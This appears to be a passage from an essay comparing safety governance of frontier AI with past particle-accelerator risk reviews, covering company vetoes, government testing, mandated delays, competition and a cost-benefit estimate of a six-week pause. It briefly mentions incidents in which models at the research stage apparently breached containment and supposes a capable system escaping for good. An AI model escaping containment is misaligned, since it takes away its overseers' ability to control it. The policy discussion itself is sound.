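Some reassessment of AI risks is now compulsory. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that under European rules OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and must revise a report if later training or new connections to other software raise the risk. A similar rule would have forced Brookhaven to reassess RHIC's risks when its collision rate rose.

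IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI has also proposed having several senior people, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the safety case for each training run, with any one of them able to veto the run. The executives in charge would be held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews, and training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. The four physicists on Brookhaven's panel could give advice but had no veto.

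Everyone with a veto would still work for the company. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whoever is right, a company can reorganise its own reviewers, but it could not have reorganised CERN's Scientific Policy Committee.

Amodei's proposals of 30 November would move some of the power outside the AI companies. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models, and the government could block the training or use of a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. If Congress agreed, American officials would have a power over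 private AI training that no regulator outside the Department of Energy ever had over RHIC.

Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), wants to go further and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, considers a pause or a ban infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first.

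### Rivals, stages and benefits

A year's delay to the LHC would have postponed some physics, but it would not have let a less careful laboratory make the same collisions first. Parson guesses that Brookhaven's safety assessments and any delay cost at most a few million dollars. Amodei, by contrast, describes a six-week delay as "very substantial" because the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI complains that it bears the cost of its pauses without knowing whether its rivals apply comparable standards. Its monitoring alone adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use.

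Competition weakens the case for one company to stop alone, since the others may build the same thing. It also makes a company's assurances less trustworthy, because caution costs money. These are reasons to prefer rules that bind every developer, which both companies now say they want.

Developers can also release AI gradually, first to researchers, then to staff, then to the public, and can withdraw a model that misbehaves. Plaga proposed something similar for the LHC, asking CERN to raise its energy in steps. Gradual release is more useful for AI, because developers can learn from small failures. But the July and September incidents both took place at the research stage, when the models were supposed to be contained. And if a capable enough system escaped for good, that failure would be as irreversible as a strangelet disaster.

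The claimed benefits are much larger too. Lehane and Amodei both mention new medicines, and Amodei adds poverty reduction. Kent accepted that benefits can justify a risk, and the break-even method used for RHIC also works here. If faster AI progress would save a million lives a year, which is a generous assumption, a six-week delay would mean about 115,000 more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than about 1 in 70,000, even ignoring future generations.

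On Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent, the delay would need to remove only one part in 7,000 of the danger, compared with one part in 260 on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent. Whether a six-week delay can do that depends on how the company uses the time and whether its rivals also wait. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and that more than 100 others will follow.
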